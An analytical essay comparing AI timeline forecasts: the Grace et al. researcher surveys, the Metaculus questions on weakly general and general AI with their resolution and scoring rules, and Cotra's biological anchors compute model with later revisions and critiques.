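The narrow tasks could help settle which version is better. Levermore scored only the answers given as years, because the earliest date in the other version was ten years away. That date arrived in mid-2026, so someone could now score both versions on the same 32 tasks. If the people who gave probabilities did better, that would be a modest reason to give more weight to the later dates for HLMI, since short-term accuracy may not carry over to longer-term forecasts.

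### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first three rounds show how much depends on whether the question is about tasks or occupations:

| Round | Replies | 10% and 50% dates for HLMI | 10% and 50% dates for full automation of occupations | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025, 2061 | 2036, 2138 | 77 years |
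| 2022 | 738 | 2029, 2060 | 2050, 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027, 2047 | 2037, 2116 | 69 years |

The gap has been at least 69 years in every survey, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so fear of a disaster could also have delayed the other date, though the fear would have to be very strong to add 69 years.

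Grace and colleagues also took a third approach, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating from each answer at a constant pace gave a median wait of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. The 19 years is probably too long for the areas concerned, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. But the calculation gives the earlier date only limited support, because systems could reach human-level performance in most areas of AI research without reaching it at every task.

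Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, the most common category was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77, ahead of healthcare with 56. Three years later, programming and mathematics are the fields where AI has advanced the most. Perhaps people see the difficulties in their own work more easily than those in a nurse's or an electrician's.

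### What changed between the rounds

The combined forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time.

The researchers seem to have changed their minds after seeing the new systems. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the original two and the four new ones differed by only about three months on HLMI. Changing their minds was sensible, but it also means the 2022 forecast gave too little weight to progress of this kind, much of which was already under way in the laboratories.

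Forecasts for the narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 had earlier forecasts and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Grace and colleagues also added seven harder tasks in 2023. The 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, but AI had helped to solve two of those by November 2026. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was far too late, even though they had already seen GPT-4. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house sooner, after 17 years.

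Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and got 524 replies. Their 50% date was 2060, but for their easier version of human-level machine intelligence, so its closeness to the main series' dates of 2061 and 2060 is hard to interpret. In the discussion of *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of the 2019 team pointed out that people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the same questions both times. Their answers can show more directly than the other rounds how the same people changed their minds.

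AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the 2024 round, describes respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If each round's forecasts had fully used the evidence available, later revisions should have been about as likely to move the dates later as earlier. The repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that respondents have been slow to account for progress, though a few rounds can't prove it.

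Sarma and colleagues also worry that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to answer. The response rate was only 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that the organisers paid people to take part so that those with no special interest would answer too. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

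Not all the known imbalances in the sample make the forecast too early. People in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a more representative sample might have given an earlier date. Researchers in industry were also under-represented. People who replied may still have differed in opinion from similar people who did not, but there is no sign of a difference large enough to explain a date of 2047.

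### Tasks that AI had already done

Critics also object that the respondents gave future dates for things AI could already do, and they are largely right. In the autumn of 2023, respondents were still forecasting when AI would be able to write simple Python code and play poker at the level of the World Series. Their combined forecast put the 50% date for each between then and 2028, although Codex had been writing Python for two years and Pluribus had beaten the professionals in 2019. The survey included all ten milestones that Levermore had judged in February to have been met, and all ten got 50% dates in the future.

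Grace and colleagues say they kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. AI Impacts says it uses nearly identical questions each time to allow accurate comparisons between rounds. This is a good reason to keep the questions, but it doesn't explain the answers researchers gave.

Some of the problem comes from the format. Asking "how many years until" a task is feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet. The organisers then fit each person's answers with a curve that allows only positive waits, and average the curves. Even if a large minority thought that AI had already done a task, the combined 50% date would still lie in the future.

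The wording of the tasks also leaves room for disagreement. One task requires AI to answer *any* easily searchable factual question better than an expert with internet access. A respondent who had recently seen a chatbot invent an answer could reasonably say that this was still some way off. But it is hard to defend saying the same about writing a short sorting program in Python, so some respondents probably didn't know what existing systems could do. Each person answered questions about four tasks, often outside their own speciality, in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

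Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 and 2023 surveys and found that 15 had moved later. Four of these had to move, because the 2016 dates for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry had already passed by 2023. Forecasts for the other 11 or so moved later even though AI had progressed rapidly for seven years and the 2023 respondents expected HLMI sooner than earlier respondents had.

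The organisers cite the framing effects and the wide disagreement among respondents as signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. AI Impacts adds that people should treat the answers as rough estimates. But it also argues that policy always rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

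That is a fair defence of running the survey, but a weaker defence of quoting 2047 as though it were a measurement. If respondents' knowledge of what AI can do is only two or three years out of date, the error hardly matters for a date 24 years away, but it matters much more for a milestone expected in five years. The organisers could find out how out of date respondents are by first asking whether AI can already do the task, then asking only those who say no for a date.

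## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Surveys of researchers may be years apart, but anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time. Since 2020 the site has hosted two questions about when general AI will arrive, and writers often quote the forecasts as the date of AGI. Both questions define the event much more precisely than the surveys do, but the 2020 definitions are now outdated.

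For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines the curves into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters don't buy shares or stake money, so the site is not a prediction market. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for prizes in tournaments. Nobody loses money by leaving an outdated forecast in place, so there is good reason to give recent ones more weight.

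### "Weakly general" AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, so 5,000 days from its opening end on 26 September 2033. It asks for a single system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical graduate:

| Criterion | Best evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time in 2025, after five-minute chats | Disputed |
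| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one such version in 2023 | Almost certainly within reach |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, around the 89th percentile | Met in substance |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No public demonstration | Open |

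Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted the first three as met, by GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 respectively, which left only the Atari game. He was right that the game remained, but he was generous in counting the other three as met.

A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original questions but 78% on WinoGrande, a larger set designed to be harder to guess. Today's models would very probably pass, but companies now use harder tests and seldom publish WinoGrande scores.

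The exam had a similar complication. The criteria originally allowed at most nine SAT papers in the training data, but no outsider could check this for a model trained on much of the web. Later copies of the criteria omit the limit.

The Turing test is the most contentious of the four criteria. Nobody won the Loebner Silver Prize, and the organisers held their last contest in 2019, before the question opened. The criterion requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so another test could replace it, and Metaculus' administrators have said they expect adversarial questioning by reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes the criterion the hardest, because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. A judge can ask a chatbot for something its developer forbids, and a refusal reveals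 that it is a machine. A laboratory could train a model without such refusals, but it would have little commercial reason to build a machine that pretends to be a person.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was hard for older systems because they learned by trial and error, and the game rewards the player only after a long series of correct moves. Before 2020, researchers had built programs that got through all the rooms, but these needed far more than 100 hours of play. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal* by itself in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Such a system could probably explore 24 rooms of a game from 1984. But it would also have read descriptions of those rooms in training, so a strict judge might not accept that it had learned the game from the screen.

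### "General" AI

The harder question came seven months later, on 23 August 2020, from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its first 5,000 days end on 2 May 2034. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site that uses play money, sets out the criteria in full:

| Criterion | Best evidence | Position in December 2026 |
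|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No public demonstration | Open |
| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No public demonstration | Open |
| Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in 2024 | Met |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 world finals in collegiate programming, a harder contest | Almost certainly within reach |

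Assembling the model Ferrari is probably the biggest obstacle. A robot must handle hundreds of small parts, and the experts in the 2016 survey were too optimistic even about laundry. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could control a range of robot bodies, including a robotic arm. If they can do this well, the same system might both talk and build the car, as the question requires. The question would stay open if an AI automated all office work but could not finish the car.

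The two-hour test, at least, could be held as part of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which is due in 2029 and involves a long Turing test. Manifold's *AGI When?* notes that Metaculus forecasters once gave an 88% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030.

The question can also be settled without a demonstration of all four abilities, either by a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it could meet the criteria or by a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts of his choosing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, OpenAI was referring to AGI as its own charter defines it. OpenAI made no claim about the model-car task in Metaculus's criteria, and Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October.

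### Whether to keep the old rules

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and this is the best argument for keeping them unchanged. Hundreds of people had made forecasts under these criteria by 2023. Changing the criteria now would score those people on an event they never predicted, and would interrupt a forecasting record that goes back almost seven years.

Old rules, such as those of a question written in 2020, also make it harder for people to declare victory or defeat by changing the definition. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and accuses Marcus of changing the standard too, by demanding abilities closer to superintelligence.

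The general question used to require a score of at least 75% in each of the 57 exam subjects. That rule had been dropped by February 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, though Manifold's version still includes it. Dropping it was sensible because the exam's answer key contains errors, concentrated in subjects such as virology, so even a perfect student could have scored below 75% in one of them. The change probably didn't affect the date, because the question also requires a system to assemble a model car, and none had done so.

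The case for replacing the rules is that the answer now depends on things that have little to do with AI progress. The weak question could stay open for years because nobody organises a suitable Turing test or tests a leading model on an old video game. One trader quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more general complaint in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), describing prediction markets and Metaculus as "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

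The questions require one system to meet all the criteria, but Mollick's three successes belong to three different models, and GPT-3 couldn't even see an exam page. A newer model presumably has all their abilities, but someone still has to test it on everything. The requirement also doesn't guarantee generality. A system counts as "unified" if, roughly, it can explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it plays or builds. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* that someone could train GPT-5 further on just the exam, the language test and the game, and that the resulting model would count as unified but might well be worse at everything else.

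The headline can also mislead, because the general question's web address still calls it the "date of artificial general intelligence" and many readers will never see the Ferrari requirement. Others would say that AGI is already here. Johnson reports for the University of California, San Diego, that four scholars there concluded that current language models qualify by reasonable standards.

As a result, some of the forecasts fit together oddly. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, superintelligence arriving before general AI makes sense only if the model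 car requirement is delaying general AI.

It is probably best to leave both questions running and open better ones beside them. Metaculus can annul a question when one of its key assumptions fails, but then nobody's forecasts on it would receive a score. Readers could compare forecasts on the old and new questions to see how much of the expected wait was due to AI and how much to the wording.

### From 2050 to 2027

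The table gives the medians at several points since the questions opened. In the fourth row, the median for weakly general AI is from December 2024 and the median for general AI is from February 2025.

| When people were forecasting | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Question not yet open |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
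| Winter of 2024–25 | 14 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the year to July 2023, the median forecast on the weak question moved nearly 17 years earlier, and the median on the general question moved nearly 26 years earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* attributes this mainly to advances in language models. The group of forecasters had also changed, since only about 20 people had answered the weak question at the start, compared with 747 by July 2023.

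After that, the dates drifted later. The weak median was October 2026 in the copy that Metaculus displayed in December 2024, and by summer 2026 it had moved 20 months later. The general median was as early as April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus, but Longterm Wiki recorded it as April 2033 in February 2026. It moved to September 2032 in March 2026 and back to February 2033 in June. Between June and late October, the general median moved 27 months earlier and the weak one almost ten months earlier. GPT-6 Astra launched during that period.

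The October curves give weakly general AI more than a 75% chance of arriving within 5,000 days after its question opened. For general AI, a straight line between the 50% and 75% dates gives about a 65% chance.

### Learning or overreaction

A forecast should move when there is news, so movement alone doesn't mean it was wrong. The median date can even move later every day without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster in July 2023 had thought that weakly general AI was equally likely to arrive on any day, with a median wait of two and a half years. Until it arrived, the median wait would have stayed at two and a half years, so by June 2026 the median date would have been around the end of 2028. The community's median date was June 2028, so its delay of more than two years needs no special explanation.

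The shifts in the median date for general AI are harder to justify, because the date moved about three years later and then most of the way back. The probability of arrival by a fixed date changed more moderately. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles puts the chance of general AI by 8 November 2030 at 52% in February 2025, 35% in June 2026 and 50% in October 2026. The cumulative probability curve is so flat around its middle that a small drop in probability moves the median years later, so headlines about the median exaggerate how much forecasters have changed their minds.

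Even so, the forecasters who shifted to later dates seem to have misjudged AI progress, though not necessarily when the question's criteria would be met. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone expected. For much of that time, Metaculus forecasters were moving their dates for general AI later. They may have been thinking of the robot, whose progress could easily have lagged behind.

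The large drop in the median forecast during 2022 and 2023 looks more like learning. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, the July 2023 median will have been about 20 months too early and the July 2022 median 15 years too late. Still, frequent updating doesn't guarantee accuracy. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* described someone who reads only flat-earth websites and moves further from the truth with every update. The commenter suggested that one-sided evidence might explain why Metaculus had done worse on AI than on other subjects.

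### Scoring a forecast that changes every day

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score; both are proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gave 99% to the wrong answer scores −4.6 and one who gave 99.9% scores −6.9. For a date question, the score uses the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the date the event happened.

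To make the numbers easier to read, Metaculus converts them into a "baseline score", which is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no question the formula is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the correct answer. There is also a "peer score", which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question.

Metaculus counts each forecast for as long as it stands. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves as yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

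If a question resolves early, forecasters score zero for each remaining day until its scheduled close. Otherwise they could exploit questions such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030. Only a yes can resolve that question early, so a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first and lower the figure towards the end.

The rule is sound, but it makes scores on the AI questions oddly low, because Metaculus scheduled them to stay open until around 2200. If the weak question resolves in September 2027, it will have been open for about 4% of its scheduled time. The best possible baseline score for a date is 183, so even someone who had been perfectly right since January 2020 would receive about 8. Metaculus also calculates a "spot score" from the forecasts standing at a single moment, but for these two questions it chose two days after each opened, so the score reflects only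 the earliest forecasts and nothing people have learned since.

A more useful method would be to save the forecast at regular intervals and score each copy separately. The chance of weakly general AI by 14 October 2026, again estimated using straight lines between quartiles, was 50% in December 2024, about 44% in June 2025 and about 35% in October 2025. If it did not arrive by that date, the Brier scores are 0.25, 0.19 and 0.12. Forecasters in early 2020, whose median was 2050, would presumably have scored better than any of these, simply because they did not expect it so soon. Scoring the same copies for the end of 2027 could reverse the order.

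Even the scores for October 2026 are provisional. The rules use the date when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges decide much later. On 26 October 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates up to 23 September, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date. Others may have come from people who think a system already on sale meets all four criteria, and that someone only needs to give it the Atari game.

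## Ajeya Cotra's computing-power model of 2020

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, presented a model of when a developer could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Anyone can examine how she reached her forecast, whereas Metaculus forecasters don't have to explain how they arrived at a date. She posted the draft on 18 September 2020, so its 5,000 days end on 28 May 2034.

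Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She assumed a developer would build it by training one enormous neural network with the methods of 2020. Her forecasting model is known as "biological anchors" because she estimated how much computing power the training would take by comparing it with brains, genes and evolution.

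### The computation needed

The model counts computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Cotra reasoned that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it had taken to produce one. Epoch AI's guide to the model gives her six answers and the weight she put on each:

| Anchor | What it counts | Middle estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
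|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
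| Long-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even more | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this figure about ten-thousandfold, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and partly because AI systems had already come close to 10²⁴ without having transformative effects. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm.

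The three network anchors carry most of the weight. They multiply three quantities:

training computation = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

For the first, Cotra assumed a network about ten times as powerful as a human brain. The second is the "horizon length", roughly how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model's predictions can be checked after every word, but someone training an AI to run research projects might have to wait months for each result. Cotra called the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the model. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explains why it is hard to settle. An AI that can always write a good next sentence can write an essay without ever practising on whole essays, even though writing one looks like a long task.

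### From computation to a probability

The other half of the model estimates what a developer could afford. Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. Algorithmic progress, meaning that better methods get the same result from less computation, would halve the amount needed every two to three years. For each year, the model combines these:

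affordable computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The result is called effective computation, because it counts a doubling in efficiency the same as a doubling in hardware. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the weight on requirements below that year's effective computation. If each anchor were a single number, a developer who could afford 10³⁴ would meet the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together have 30% of the weight. At 10³⁵ the developer would also meet the medium-horizon anchor, which would bring the total to 60%. Cotra spread each anchor over several powers of ten, so the probability rises smoothly.

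The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results from the other settings she published. The median was 2090 under her conservative settings and 2040 under her aggressive ones. The probability by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%.

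That implies roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by the end of the 5,000 days, so its absence then would prove little. The model's inputs provide a better test, and researchers can check them before 2034.

### Expected and measured growth

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compared the growth rates in a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander, used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's date now looks too late. The table gives the yearly growth of each input:

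| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.2 times to 2025, then 1.4 times | About 2.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Length of training runs | No change | Longer |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective computation | 3.8 times to 2025, then 2.5 times | 10.7 to 12 times |

Cotra did well on spending. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, so her forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of two or three. Many later forecasters gave figures that were far too low. She was also close on how fast computation would get cheaper, though not on its starting price.

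Crox and Alexander give different totals for the growth in effective computation. Crox says it grew by a factor of about 12 a year, where the model expected 2.5. Alexander says it grew by a factor of 10.7, where Cotra expected 3.6. The measured figures differ slightly because Crox has physical computation growing by a factor of about 4 a year and Alexander by 3.6. The expected figures seem to describe different periods. Cotra's assumptions give 3.8 for the years to 2025, when she expected spending to rise sharply, and 2.5 after that. Alexander's post uses 3.6 both for the expected growth in effective computation and for the measured growth in physical computation.

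The forecast date depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to transformative AI at about twelve powers of ten, which fits the middle of Cotra's range. At a growth rate of g times a year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. That is 22 years if g is 3.6 and 12 years if g is 10.7, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032.

But 2042 is ten years earlier than Cotra's own median, because she didn't expect growth of 3.6 times a year to last. The next table uses her changing rates instead, including the limit on spending, and then replaces them with the measured ones:

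| Growth rates used | Years to gain twelve powers of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All Cotra's | 31 or 32 | 2052 |
| Measured growth in physical computation, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 30 | 2051 |
| Cotra's growth in physical computation, measured algorithmic progress | 15 | 2035 |
| Both as measured | 13 | 2033 |

The first row reproduces Cotra's median, so the arithmetic seems to be a fair summary of the model. Correcting the growth in physical computation alone hardly changes the date, because companies that raise spending faster also reach the limit sooner. Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 17 years, close to the end of the 5,000 days. The calculation ignores Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress, which would delay the dates in the last two rows, and assumes that algorithms will keep improving threefold every year.

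### Why the algorithmic estimate was so low

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown examined six image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

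Cotra then lowered that rate, arguing that researchers can tune their methods directly to a standard image test but couldn't tune them to a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. The argument was reasonable, but she should have raised the rate instead. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already found the big savings. Matching a 2012 image program was an easy task by 2019. Without Cotra's adjustment, the study's rate would have given a date of about 2043, so the adjustment and the study's rate each account for about half of the 17-year error.

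The measured rate is uncertain too. There are records of spending and chip prices, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in many ways. Crox lists several ways the threefold figure could mislead. Some improvements work for only one family of models and are lost in the next. Others, such as the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so their measured value depends on model size. Better algorithms may not multiply the value of computation at all, in which case effective computation would be the wrong quantity to forecast.

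For now there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips shipped by Broadcom, a large supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, measured in something like effective computation, although its author had previously expected slightly slower progress.

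### The anchors as milestones

Growth rates measure how fast developers are moving but not how far they have to go. The anchors offer a partial test of that distance. Crox estimated OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, counted with the algorithms of 2022. With the algorithms of 2020, the figure is about nine times higher, or roughly 10²⁸, the middle of the lifetime anchor. Two years later, the world economy is not growing by 20% a year. The lifetime hypothesis now looks less likely than the 5% Cotra gave it, although products take time to affect the economy and the anchor covered a wide range.

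At the measured pace, developers would reach 10³², the middle of the short-horizon anchor, in late 2028. If AI is still not transformative a few years later, the evidence will favour the longer horizons. Most of the model's probability weight will remain untested until the 2030s.

### Davidson's extension

Cotra treated the three trends as fixed, although useful AI should attract more money and help researchers find better algorithms. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added these feedback effects in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Epoch AI built a version of his model in which anyone can change the settings.

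Davidson replaced the single moment of transformative AI with a scale, the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract, his best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would require 10,000 times more effective computation. If effective computation grew 2.5-fold each year, that would take ten years. In the model, though, AI that can do a fifth of the work attracts huge investment and speeds up research, so going from 20% to 100% takes about three years, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains.

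The feedbacks brought the date forward by about a decade. Crox gives 2040 for the original central setting and Alexander gives 2043. Crox then made two changes:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower training requirement | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

After allowing for faster and slower scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's numbers, but the growth rates by themselves moved the model's date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox got the lower figure by guessing that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and working up Davidson's scale from there. He acknowledges that the guess is hard to support with evidence, and that the true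 figure could be 0.25% or 15%.

In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026. That almost certainly won't happen, since robots still can't do most physical work. In his central scenario, AI reaches that point in 2028.

### Cotra's own revisions

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

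Cotra's most important change was to lower the target. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. The new target also made short-horizon training more plausible, since code gives quick feedback and the internet has many examples of it. She found, too, that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, a gap equal to about two and a half years of growth at the rate she later used.

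One revision moved Cotra's date later rather than earlier. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this meant a good model took less computing power to train. But Cotra's forecast fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data. Readers correctly objected that a discovery that makes AI easier to build can't make it arrive later, which shows how much the result depended on taking the comparison with the brain literally.

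None of the listed changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader asked whether Cotra still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. Cotra therefore seems to have reviewed her 2020 forecast without changing the assumption that did most to make its predicted date later.

Her new probabilities also rose unevenly. They implied a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. When readers pointed this out, Cotra was tempted to move the 10% to 2027 or 2028. The original 10% forecast is about to lapse, but that is very weak evidence that it was too high.

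### Critics and replies

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law describes. The simplified arithmetic partly supports him, since the date would move from 2052 to about 2080 if prices had stopped falling in 2020. But stopping algorithmic progress would have the same effect, because Cotra assumed the same rate for both. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that the evidence for algorithmic progress was thin. Alexander concludes that he was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, but that he should have worried more about algorithmic progress than about the price of computation.

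Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the most useful technical criticism. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he adjusted several assumptions and got a median of 2036. He also objected that Cotra treated the training requirement as uncertain over many powers of ten but entered single values for the rates at which computing prices fall and algorithms improve, which made the model overconfident. If she had allowed even a modest chance that algorithms were improving threefold a year, the model would have assigned a probability of more than 8% to the years before 2030. A formal sensitivity analysis would have shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

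Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. In a December 2021 essay, he argued that we can infer almost nothing from the brain's computation about how much a machine of a different design needs, and that researchers would probably find a new approach long before 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that the model was a tool for informing a forecast, not a complete forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on the date. Careful readers did use the model this way, but many others quoted 2050 as the answer.

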